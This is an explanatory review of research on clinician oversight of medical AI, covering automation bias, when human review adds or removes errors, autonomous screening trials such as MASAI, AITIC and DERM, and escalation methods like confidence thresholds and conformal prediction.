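Psychologists have usually explained over-reliance on machines in terms of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that a machine appears to be handling well. This is often sensible, because a doctor who repeated every laboratory test to check the result would have little time for patients.

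A reliable system gives reviewers very little practice at finding errors. If software is wrong once in 200 outputs, someone who checks 50 a day will encounter an error about every four days, and may never find out which output was wrong. Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload. The experiments provide little evidence about how well reviewers catch rare errors, because their participants encountered errors far more often. The advice was wrong in about one in eight decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, in 12 of the 40 test mammograms, and in three of the six cases for the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. Errors that frequent give people good reason to become suspicious, so the catch rate could well be lower in ordinary work.

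HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* that blames time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints for "superficial reviews and cursory approvals". The viewpoint argues this without measuring it. It is probably right about many clinics, but time can't be the whole explanation. The Pakistani doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, longer than the median consultation in the Kenyan trial.

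*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. An endoscopist can look again at a patch of bowel that the software has marked, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis of a rare disease has to do much of the reasoning that the software was supposed to save.

Disagreeing with an AI tool can also take more work than agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor must document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the software turns out to be right. This gives a tired doctor at the end of a clinic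 several reasons to order the biopsy, even though the patient may not need it.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

A simple formula shows when review is worthwhile. Suppose software produces N outputs and a share *e* of them are wrong. A clinician reviews them all, catches a share *c* of the errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs.

The software makes N*e* errors. The clinician misses N*e*(1 − *c*) of them. There are also N(1 − *e*) correct outputs, and the clinician turns N(1 − *e*)*f* of those into new errors. The total after review is:

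N[*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct outputs. These rates are fairly generous.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | New errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
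| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | about 100 | about 120 |

When the AI's error rate is 2%, review slightly reduces the number of errors. At 0.5%, an equally accurate reviewer more than doubles it, because the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of the correct outputs, which adds more errors than there were to catch.

Review reduces the total only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently *e* > *f*/(*c* + *f*). For this reviewer, the break-even error rate is about 1.6%. As software improves, a reviewer has to be more careful about overturning its output to avoid doing harm. The models in the trials above are now well behind the best available, so this problem is likely to grow.

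The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are in medicine. Suppose the software's errors are missed cases of serious disease, while the reviewer's new errors are unnecessary referrals. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer prevents 30 missed cases and adds about 100 referrals. Review is still worthwhile if a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and most people would say it is for sight-threatening eye disease. But a reviewer can also add missed cases by wrongly dismissing correct warnings. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and assumes that *c* stays the same as errors become rarer, which is doubtful.

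The figure of 60% for *c* looks high. Clinicians in Kenya kept out 42% of the harmful recommendations. When given a wrong suggestion, the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still gave the right rating 20% to 46% of the time, depending on their experience.

We can calculate both numbers for one group of doctors from Chanda and colleagues' published counts. The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 the AI got right, so *f* was about 10%. If those rates stayed fixed, review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong in about a quarter of cases or more.

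This is a harsh test of review, because the doctors were answering exam questions across all of dermatology and were not hired as specialist checkers. A grader who reads retinal photographs every day probably overturns far fewer correct results. But a hospital that wants to rely on review should measure how often its own staff catch errors and how often they overturn correct results, and the second rate is easy to forget.

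### Doctors alone, AI alone, and both together

By the same counts, the doctors alone would have made 215 errors, doctors with the AI made 128, and the AI alone would have made 92. The combination is therefore an improvement if it replaces doctors working alone, but not if it replaces the AI working alone.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let a random half use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

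A later trial by the same group had more favorable results for doctors using GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium*, they did better on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, though they took longer. They still did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone.

The pattern also appears outside medicine. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues covered clinicians and language models. Clinicians with a model generally did better than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but teams did not reliably beat their better member, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities*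 (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). The studies in the meta-analysis varied a lot, and many were at risk of bias.

These results do not mean that AI alone would be better in a clinic. In written cases, the software gets a tidy summary that somebody else has prepared, whereas a doctor has to get the story from a frightened patient and notice what the patient has left out. The trials also mostly score diagnosis or reasoning rather than what happens to the patient.

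There is also good evidence that clinicians can contribute information that a second model would not. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues that compared doctors and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. The doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another, and groups that combined humans and AI made the most accurate diagnoses. But the information clinicians contribute is hard to preserve once they have seen the AI's answer.

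Doctors' errors overlap with the AI's even before the AI can influence them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 44 of these the doctors had given a wrong answer before seeing its advice. If the errors had been independent, the number would have been about 27. Doctors who never gave in to wrong advice could still have caught only 48 of the 92 errors.

### The case that the clinician is not a failsafe

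Toro-Tobon and colleagues use problems like these to argue against relying on a "clinician in the loop" for safety. In their account, regulators and WHO have borrowed the idea from engineering, and it lets hospitals adopt new systems quickly while appearing to keep patients safe. But the clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they must now also watch software whose reasoning they can't see and interpret each output for a particular patient. The arrangement assumes that they can reliably detect the software's errors while caring for patients. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this assumption fragile, and they also argue that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

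The article probably overstates how uniform official policy is. It says that the FDA, the EU and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but the EU's AI Act, for example, requires only that people be able to override a medical device and stop it. The article's central claim still fits the evidence well. Engineers call a mechanism "failsafe" if it leaves a system in a safe state when something else breaks, and a check that misses more than half of the dangerous recommendations does not do that.

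The article also points out that hospitals use very different kinds of AI, some of which no regulator has examined. Emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores, and general practices use general-purpose language models. A clinician's review may be the only check on these tools, so weaknesses in that review matter most for them.

A review that stops 42% of harmful recommendations is still worth having if it doesn't spoil too many good ones. The formula also supports keeping the reviewer if a product's error rate is high or unknown. But a developer or hospital should not use the presence of a reviewer to justify accepting a less accurate system or failing to test the system and reviewer together.

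### Can better review solve the problem?

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these experiments tested it in a poor form. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first, with no training or structured review process, is bound to be a weak check. Researchers have tested, to some extent, three changes that might help.

**Independent first reading.** Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and that the site treat any disagreement as a safety signal. The idea is sensible, but it has less evidence behind it than one might expect. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded an answer first and still gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of the 48 cases where they had the chance. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so we don't know how much worse the doctors would have done without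 recording their own answer first.

The AI's opinion also needs to be independent of the clinician's. Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which a language model gave its opinion either before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it went second, and 3% of the time when it went first. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation, although it is closer to repetition than to an independent opinion.

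Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital can then count how often its doctors abandoned a correct first answer. It can't distinguish careful agreement from reflexive agreement if it records only the final decision.

**Structured workflows.** Chen and colleagues cite the Everett trial as evidence that a structured workflow can improve diagnostic reasoning where access to AI alone does not. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), probably the largest study of a workflow in real care, examined 39,849 visits to Penda Health's clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. Some of the authors work for Penda Health or for OpenAI,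 which makes the underlying model.

The later randomised trial of a very similar tool found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no significant reduction in treatment failure. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In this workflow, the software checks the clinician, who still sees every patient, so the results don't show that a clinician can check software that works by itself.

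The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training, plenty of time and were free to ignore the model. These conditions meet much of what Duke Health lists as necessary for meaningful oversight, but wrong advice still lowered the doctors' scores. Because every doctor in the trial had taken the course, it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation because all of them had AI training.

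Warnings may be an easier option. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* tested different ways of telling people about an AI's errors in three experiments. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples for a made-up disease, and warnings reduced how much they adopted the AI's mistakes. These results don't show whether a warning would still work on a radiologist who had seen it every day for a year.

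Independent reading has the best rationale of these options, but it is also the most expensive. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases that the AI gets right, the AI alone is wrong in 60 that the clinician gets right, and both are wrong in 15. Always following the clinician would result in 95 errors, and always following the AI would result in 75. The total would fall to 15 only if someone settled all 140 disagreements correctly.

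Neither the clinician nor the AI is a fair judge of those disagreements, so Amoei and colleagues would send them to a second clinician who was not involved. England's eye-screening programme already uses arbitration graders in a similar way. But the service now needs one expert to read all 1,000 cases in full and another to review at least 140 of them, which takes more expert time than working without the software.

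## Where has AI worked safely without an expert reading every case?

The best evidence comes from breast screening. A large randomised trial in Sweden used one radiologist instead of two for most examinations, and its main safety measure got no worse. The evidence for removing both radiologists is promising but weaker, because in most of the studies doctors still read the cases that the software had cleared. Some products already make decisions by themselves in eye screening, skin cancer services and routine health checks, but each is limited to one narrow question.

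### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify the examinations that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

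In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

A trial that removes readers has to check for missed cancers, so MASAI used interval cancers as its main measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years if the woman has had her last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew later. They also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

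The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. In a group of about 53,000 women, that margin would allow roughly 19 extra interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed narrowly, because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%"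 therefore overstates the result, since a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, whether or not finding it helped the woman. Combined with the interval cancers, the sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers turned up between rounds. Many of the rest would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help, but some might never have made the woman ill.

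The trial also removed the second reader in most cases while giving the remaining one AI marks on the image. It can't show how the software would have done without a radiologist, but it offers some reassurance about automation bias. If the Swedish radiologists overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked, as readers did in the small NHS experiment, the effect was not large enough to make the whole arrangement worse than two people working without AI.

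### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial called AITIC went further, testing a strategy in which examinations that the software rated low risk counted as normal without a reader (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). It covered 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024, who were aged 50 to 71 according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The software again scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

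AITIC had a paired design, so the researchers applied both strategies to every woman. Two radiologists also read each examination in the usual way, without AI, including those the software had cleared. The researchers could therefore count the cancers in the examinations that the software had cleared, and those women were still diagnosed. A paired trial also needs fewer participants than a randomised one, because it compares two readings of the same examinations rather than two groups of women.

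| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with no reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy reduced reading by 63.6% and found more cancers, but it failed the test on recalls because the recall rate rose by 14.8%, above the preset margin of 5%. About 220 more women were called back, of whom 30 had cancer and about 190 did not.

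Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. The AI strategy missed 24 of these, and the standard one missed 54. Of the 24, 11 were in examinations that the software cleared and no radiologist read, or about one for every 1,800 such examinations. The other 13, slightly more than half, were in examinations that two radiologists had read with the software's help.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. Based on the published workload figures, that is about 1 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary mammograms. There were too few missed cancers to be sure the rates differ. But the AI strategy also brought no clear gain in detection with tomosynthesis, so a clinic that uses tomosynthesis has less reason to expect AITIC's headline result.

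The figure of 11 is also a minimum, because it includes only cancers that the radiologists found. In MASAI's control group, about a quarter of the known cancers appeared between rounds, after two radiologists had cleared the images. Some women whom the software cleared in Córdoba probably had cancers that neither strategy detected. AITIC can't compare the strategies' interval cancers either, because each woman had both readings and nobody can attribute a later cancer to one strategy. A randomised trial in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations could make that comparison, but some women would then depend on the software alone.

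Elías-Cabot's team says that a service would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before it removed the readers (quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*).

### Eye screening in ordinary clinics

Eye screening was the first of these fields in which software was allowed to decide by itself. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial of IDx-DR in 2018. It enrolled 900 adults from ten American primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff photographed their eyes, and the software decided whether each person had more than mild disease. A specialist reading centre then graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

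Among the 819 people with complete results, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It therefore missed about one in eight people with the disease. A positive result meant referral to an eye specialist, and a negative one meant another test in a year. This is reasonable for a disease that usually gets worse slowly, especially for patients who might otherwise have had no eye examination. But the trial measured accuracy on one day and did not follow the people the software missed.

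The North East London study is more recent and far larger, and its eight products differed enough that a hospital can't assume a product is safe because a similar one is. But the software did not decide any patient's care in the study. The English proposal is more like the Spanish strategy than the Swedish one, but no trial like AITIC supports it.

### Skin lesions and the cost of a second look

DERM, software from the company Skin Analytics, assesses suspicious moles and other skin lesions. In the NHS, a GP refers the patient to the urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer. Staff then photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens, and the software suggests a diagnosis. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to keep an eye on the lesion if DERM labels it benign, while a dermatologist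 reviews the case if DERM labels it as cancer or pre-cancer.

The potential saving is large. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. But DERM is unsuitable for lesions that are hidden by hair, on the palms, soles or nails, or on moist surfaces such as the inside of the mouth. About a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible.

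NICE's committee looked at two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. In one, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers, and dermatologists who assessed photographs detected 97.0%. In the other, DERM detected 96.0%, and dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%. The committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive. This is a weaker finding than MASAI's because neither study tested for equivalence, and the first was so small that a serious difference could have gone undetected. Its confidence interval for DERM ran from 84.7% to 98.1%.

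DERM was also much worse than dermatologists seeing patients in person at recognising harmless lesions, with a specificity of 45.0% against their 77.4%. DERM and the dermatologists were about even when the comparison used photographs.

NICE also considered having a professional check DERM's answer, which it calls a second read. Its external assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, a second read could raise this to about 98%. At two NHS trusts, though, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharge decisions.

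As a rough example, suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions and 60 are cancers. At 95% sensitivity, it wrongly clears three of them, and a second read reduces that to about 1.2 on average. At the specificity of about 70% recorded at those two trusts, DERM would correctly clear about 660 harmless lesions, but the second reader would send 260 to 330 of them to a dermatologist. That is roughly 150 to 180 extra appointments for each additional cancer found. These rates come from different sources, and some of the extra appointments may be useful, because DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion and two kinds of pre-cancer. In terms of the formula for when review is worthwhile, this reviewer catches more errors than most of the doctors in the experiments did, but also rejects nearly half of the correct answers.

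Many patients would probably still want the second read, since a missed melanoma can kill. NICE's lay members said they were worried about AI without a professional's review. But the extra appointments take up much of the dermatologist time that DERM is supposed to save, while other patients with suspected cancer wait to be seen.

NICE first recommended more research. Its final guidance, *Recommendations*, allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. Services must monitor DERM's performance regularly and provide a professional review for people with black or brown skin. For other patients, a second read is one of several protections to add when necessary. NHS England suggests that each site begin with a second read and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not say how sites should measure that confidence.

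The manufacturer has since published much more data. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% depending on the type of lesion, and 99.5% of the lesions that DERM classified as benign were not skin cancer. All the researchers work for or with the company. As in AITIC, a dermatologist gave every lesion a second read, so the study could measure what the software would have missed while patients were still protected by the dermatologist's check. It does not show what happens without a second reader. For lesions judged benign and not biopsied, the study took the dermatologist's opinion as the truth, so a cancer that both the software and the dermatologist missed would count as a correct result.

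Accurate triage may not shorten the queue either. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared waiting times at 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI triage system, and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. The study can't show why, but ineligible lesions and second reads would reduce the benefit. So would patients moving from the urgent queue to the routine one, which NICE's clinical experts warned about.

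### Normal chest X-rays

Software for chest X-rays tries to identify images with nothing wrong in them, rather than look for one disease. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, writes a report only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves all the others to a radiologist. It received European certification in March 2022, which Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes as the first for a fully autonomous AI product in medical imaging. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses it for check-ups on employees, drivers and people who plan to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

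How much work such software can save depends heavily on who the patients are. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and estimated how many X-rays each system got right and wrong. The table below uses their counts for five of the studies. The last column shows how many abnormal X-rays would go unread for every 1,000 the software clears.

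| Patients | Share with an abnormal X-ray | Sensitivity | Share the software cleared | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health checks, Moscow | 45% | 99.9% | 55% | 0.9 |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 72% | 0.8 |
| General population, India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 61% | 97.6% | 29% | 50 |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 77 |

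The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, while the Danish hospitals' software missed fewer than 1%. The Indian software still has a much better figure in the last column because almost everyone in that sample was healthy. When disease is rare, a vendor can truthfully report that 99.9% of the cases its product clears are normal, even if the product is poor at finding disease. The same caution applies to DERM's 99.5%. Buyers also need to know the product's sensitivity and how common disease was among the people tested.

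The Danish system cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, which the review wrongly lists as 28% of all X-rays. It cleared only 130 of all 1,529, so a hospital that expected to save more than a quarter of its reading would be disappointed. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) found a possible saving of about 20% on X-rays of GPs' patients at two trusts.

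The Moscow study is probably the most important of the 11, because it was prospective and very large. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* reports that three AI products sorted 575,549 examinations, with clinically significant discrepancies in 0.05%. But by the review's counts, the software raised no false alarms in more than 315,000 normal examinations. That is hard to believe of any test, and may reflect how the researchers decided what was abnormal. The same person led both the study and the review. The review rates the overall certainty of the evidence as low, and only two of its studies were prospective.

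Counting errors also doesn't show how serious they are. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients. When the researchers set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists did, its mistakes were on average worse for the patients. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software doesn't. On more cautious settings, with sensitivity of at least 98%, the software made fewer critical mistakes than the radiologists and could still clear between a quarter and half of the unremarkable X-rays. Plesner concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to replace one.

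A patient may still need more tests after a chest X-ray is correctly reported as normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. The paper also points out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. The lungs of a healthy 25-year-old look different from those of an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease, and studies disagree about whether harmless changes count as normal.

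Fully autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK for now. According to Nash and colleagues, medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign off each report. This rule is separate from general medical device law. It would presumably also prevent a British clinic from copying AITIC, since mammograms are X-rays, but it does not apply to photographs of skin or eyes.

### What the successes share, and where the evidence is thin

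Each of these systems answers one question about one kind of image, taken in much the same way each time. This makes them much easier to test than, say, software that renews prescriptions, where the relevant facts may be scattered across a patient's record or missing from it. The software also stays the same long enough to test. NICE's *The technologies* notes that DERM's algorithm does not update itself.

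They also refer patients with positive results to a radiologist, dermatologist or eye specialist before anyone starts treatment, so a false alarm usually leads to lost time and worry, and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. The software acts alone only when it clears someone. That limits the harm it can do, but it also means that nobody is checking for the dangerous mistakes, where it clears a patient who has the disease.

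Researchers can find those mistakes only if they later learn whether the patient had the disease. Breast screening studies are strong here because biopsies confirm cancers, and MASAI could count the cancers that appeared after a normal result. Chest X-ray studies are much weaker because most compare the software with radiologists' opinions. This is one reason to trust the mammography results more, even though some of the chest X-ray studies are ten times larger.

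The evidence is also thin for some groups of patients. MASAI's results were encouraging for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, with a sensitivity of 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). DERM has been tested on few cases in darker skin. One of the two studies that NICE compared included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1%. The company reports that DERM has missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the small number of cases makes this less reassuring.

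If a test misses none of *n* cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. If that share held among the 9,643 skin cancers in the manufacturer's latest data, at most 48 would be in these groups. Even if the test missed none of those 48, its true miss rate for these groups could still be as high as about 6%. NICE's decision to keep the second read for these patients therefore seems right, although it also gives them less of whatever benefit autonomous triage brings.

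AITIC's results differed between ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis even though the clinic, the software and the radiologists were the same. A hospital that buys a new scanner or a new version of the software therefore can't be sure that the published error rates still apply.

The largest gap is the lack of long follow-up. MASAI followed women for two years, and AITIC can't be used to compare the strategies over time. If DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, the patient may come back months later, possibly to a different hospital, and the error can't be counted until someone connects the two visits. Nash and colleagues expect that relying on staff to report such incidents would not be enough, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices. They suggest auditing a sample of the X-rays that the software has called normal.

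## How does a system decide which cases to send to an expert?

Most escalation systems combine a few fixed rules with an estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong. In tests, software has been fairly good at picking out its own doubtful cases. But it can't escalate an error it has no sign of, so a service also needs to check some of the cases the software didn't escalate.

### Rules that clinicians write

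The simplest method is to list the cases that the software may never decide. DERM does not assess moles on the palms or soles, and the English eye-screening proposal sends every unreadable image to a person. Clinicians can test such rules in advance and explain them to patients. The rules also work when the model is wrong but has high confidence, because they don't depend on its confidence.

Some referral rules account for missing information. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) reports that when researchers hid radiologists' conclusions, AI agents misdiagnosed more of the cases they accepted without clinician review. In one setting, even a stronger model did not reach the required accuracy, and only sending every case to a clinician prevented unsafe acceptance.

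But rules cover only the problems someone foresaw. In the same study, one harder type of liver cancer normally made up 10% to 15% of cases. When its share rose to 20% or more, accuracy among the accepted cases approached or fell below the 95% target. A rule that checks each record separately could easily miss this change.

### A threshold on confidence

The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer, now called selective prediction, goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and the developers use cases with known answers to choose a threshold. If the most likely answer's probability is above the threshold, the system acts on that answer. Otherwise, it sends the case to an expert. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the cases the system keeps and more work for the experts.

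In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the records of 546 emergency admissions. Their agent chose which tests to look at, made a diagnosis and gave it a confidence score. They set the confidence threshold at 0.70 so that the agent would keep about half the cases.

| | Cases | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 269 | 265 (98.5%) | 4 |
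| Escalated | 277 | 210 (75.8%) | 67 |

The threshold caught 67 of the 71 errors, which is a good result. However, 130 of the 269 kept cases were appendicitis, and the agent got all of those right. Every patient also had one of 12 diseases, whereas many patients in a real emergency department have none of them.

A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tried a similar method on 41,469 past mammograms, using half to set the thresholds and half to test them (Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). The software estimated the chance of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty was low enough for the software to decide 38% of examinations alone, and two radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 with this strategy and 6.7 with ordinary double reading, and recalls hardly changed. In one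 examination where the radiologists had found cancer, the software gave a normal result with low uncertainty. The study was retrospective, so the software did not affect any woman's care.

Verboom's team estimated uncertainty separately because many models are not well calibrated, and their stated probabilities are often too high. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time. The choice of method can matter a lot. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that, for software that outlines structures in medical images, sending the most doubtful 10% for review reduced errors by 43.2% with one method and 14.7% with another.

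### What the conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, replaces the single answer with a set of plausible answers and a guarantee about how often the set contains the truth. A simple version, with a 90% target, works like this:

1. Collect 99 patients whose true diagnosis is known and whom the model did not train on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
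3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, keep every answer with a score of 0.7 or less, meaning every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new patient an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of disease, only "healthy" stays in the set, and the system can clear the patient. If the chances are 60% and 40%, both answers stay in the set, so the system sends the case to an expert.

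*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 794 prostate biopsies. The AI alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist.

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the ones used to set the limit. It is also an average over all patients, so fewer than 90% of those with the disease may have "disease" in their set. If 0.6% of women screened have cancer, software that cleared everyone would be right 99.4% of the time and meet a 99% target, but it would miss every cancer.

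In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem. They studied a model that predicted which of 123 lung cancer patients would die within two years; 28 did. After they adjusted the model to the death rate in this group, only 42.5% of patients needed human review, and the model's prediction sets still contained the true outcome 91% of the time. But the system would have skipped human review for 39% of the patients who died.

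Setting a separate limit for each outcome reduced that 39% to 1.7%, but only by sending nearly 96% of patients to review. There were too few deaths to set a less cautious limit. A 90% guarantee for people with the disease needs at least 9 known cases, and a 99% guarantee needs 99. At a prevalence of 0.6%, finding 99 cancers would take about 16,500 examinations.

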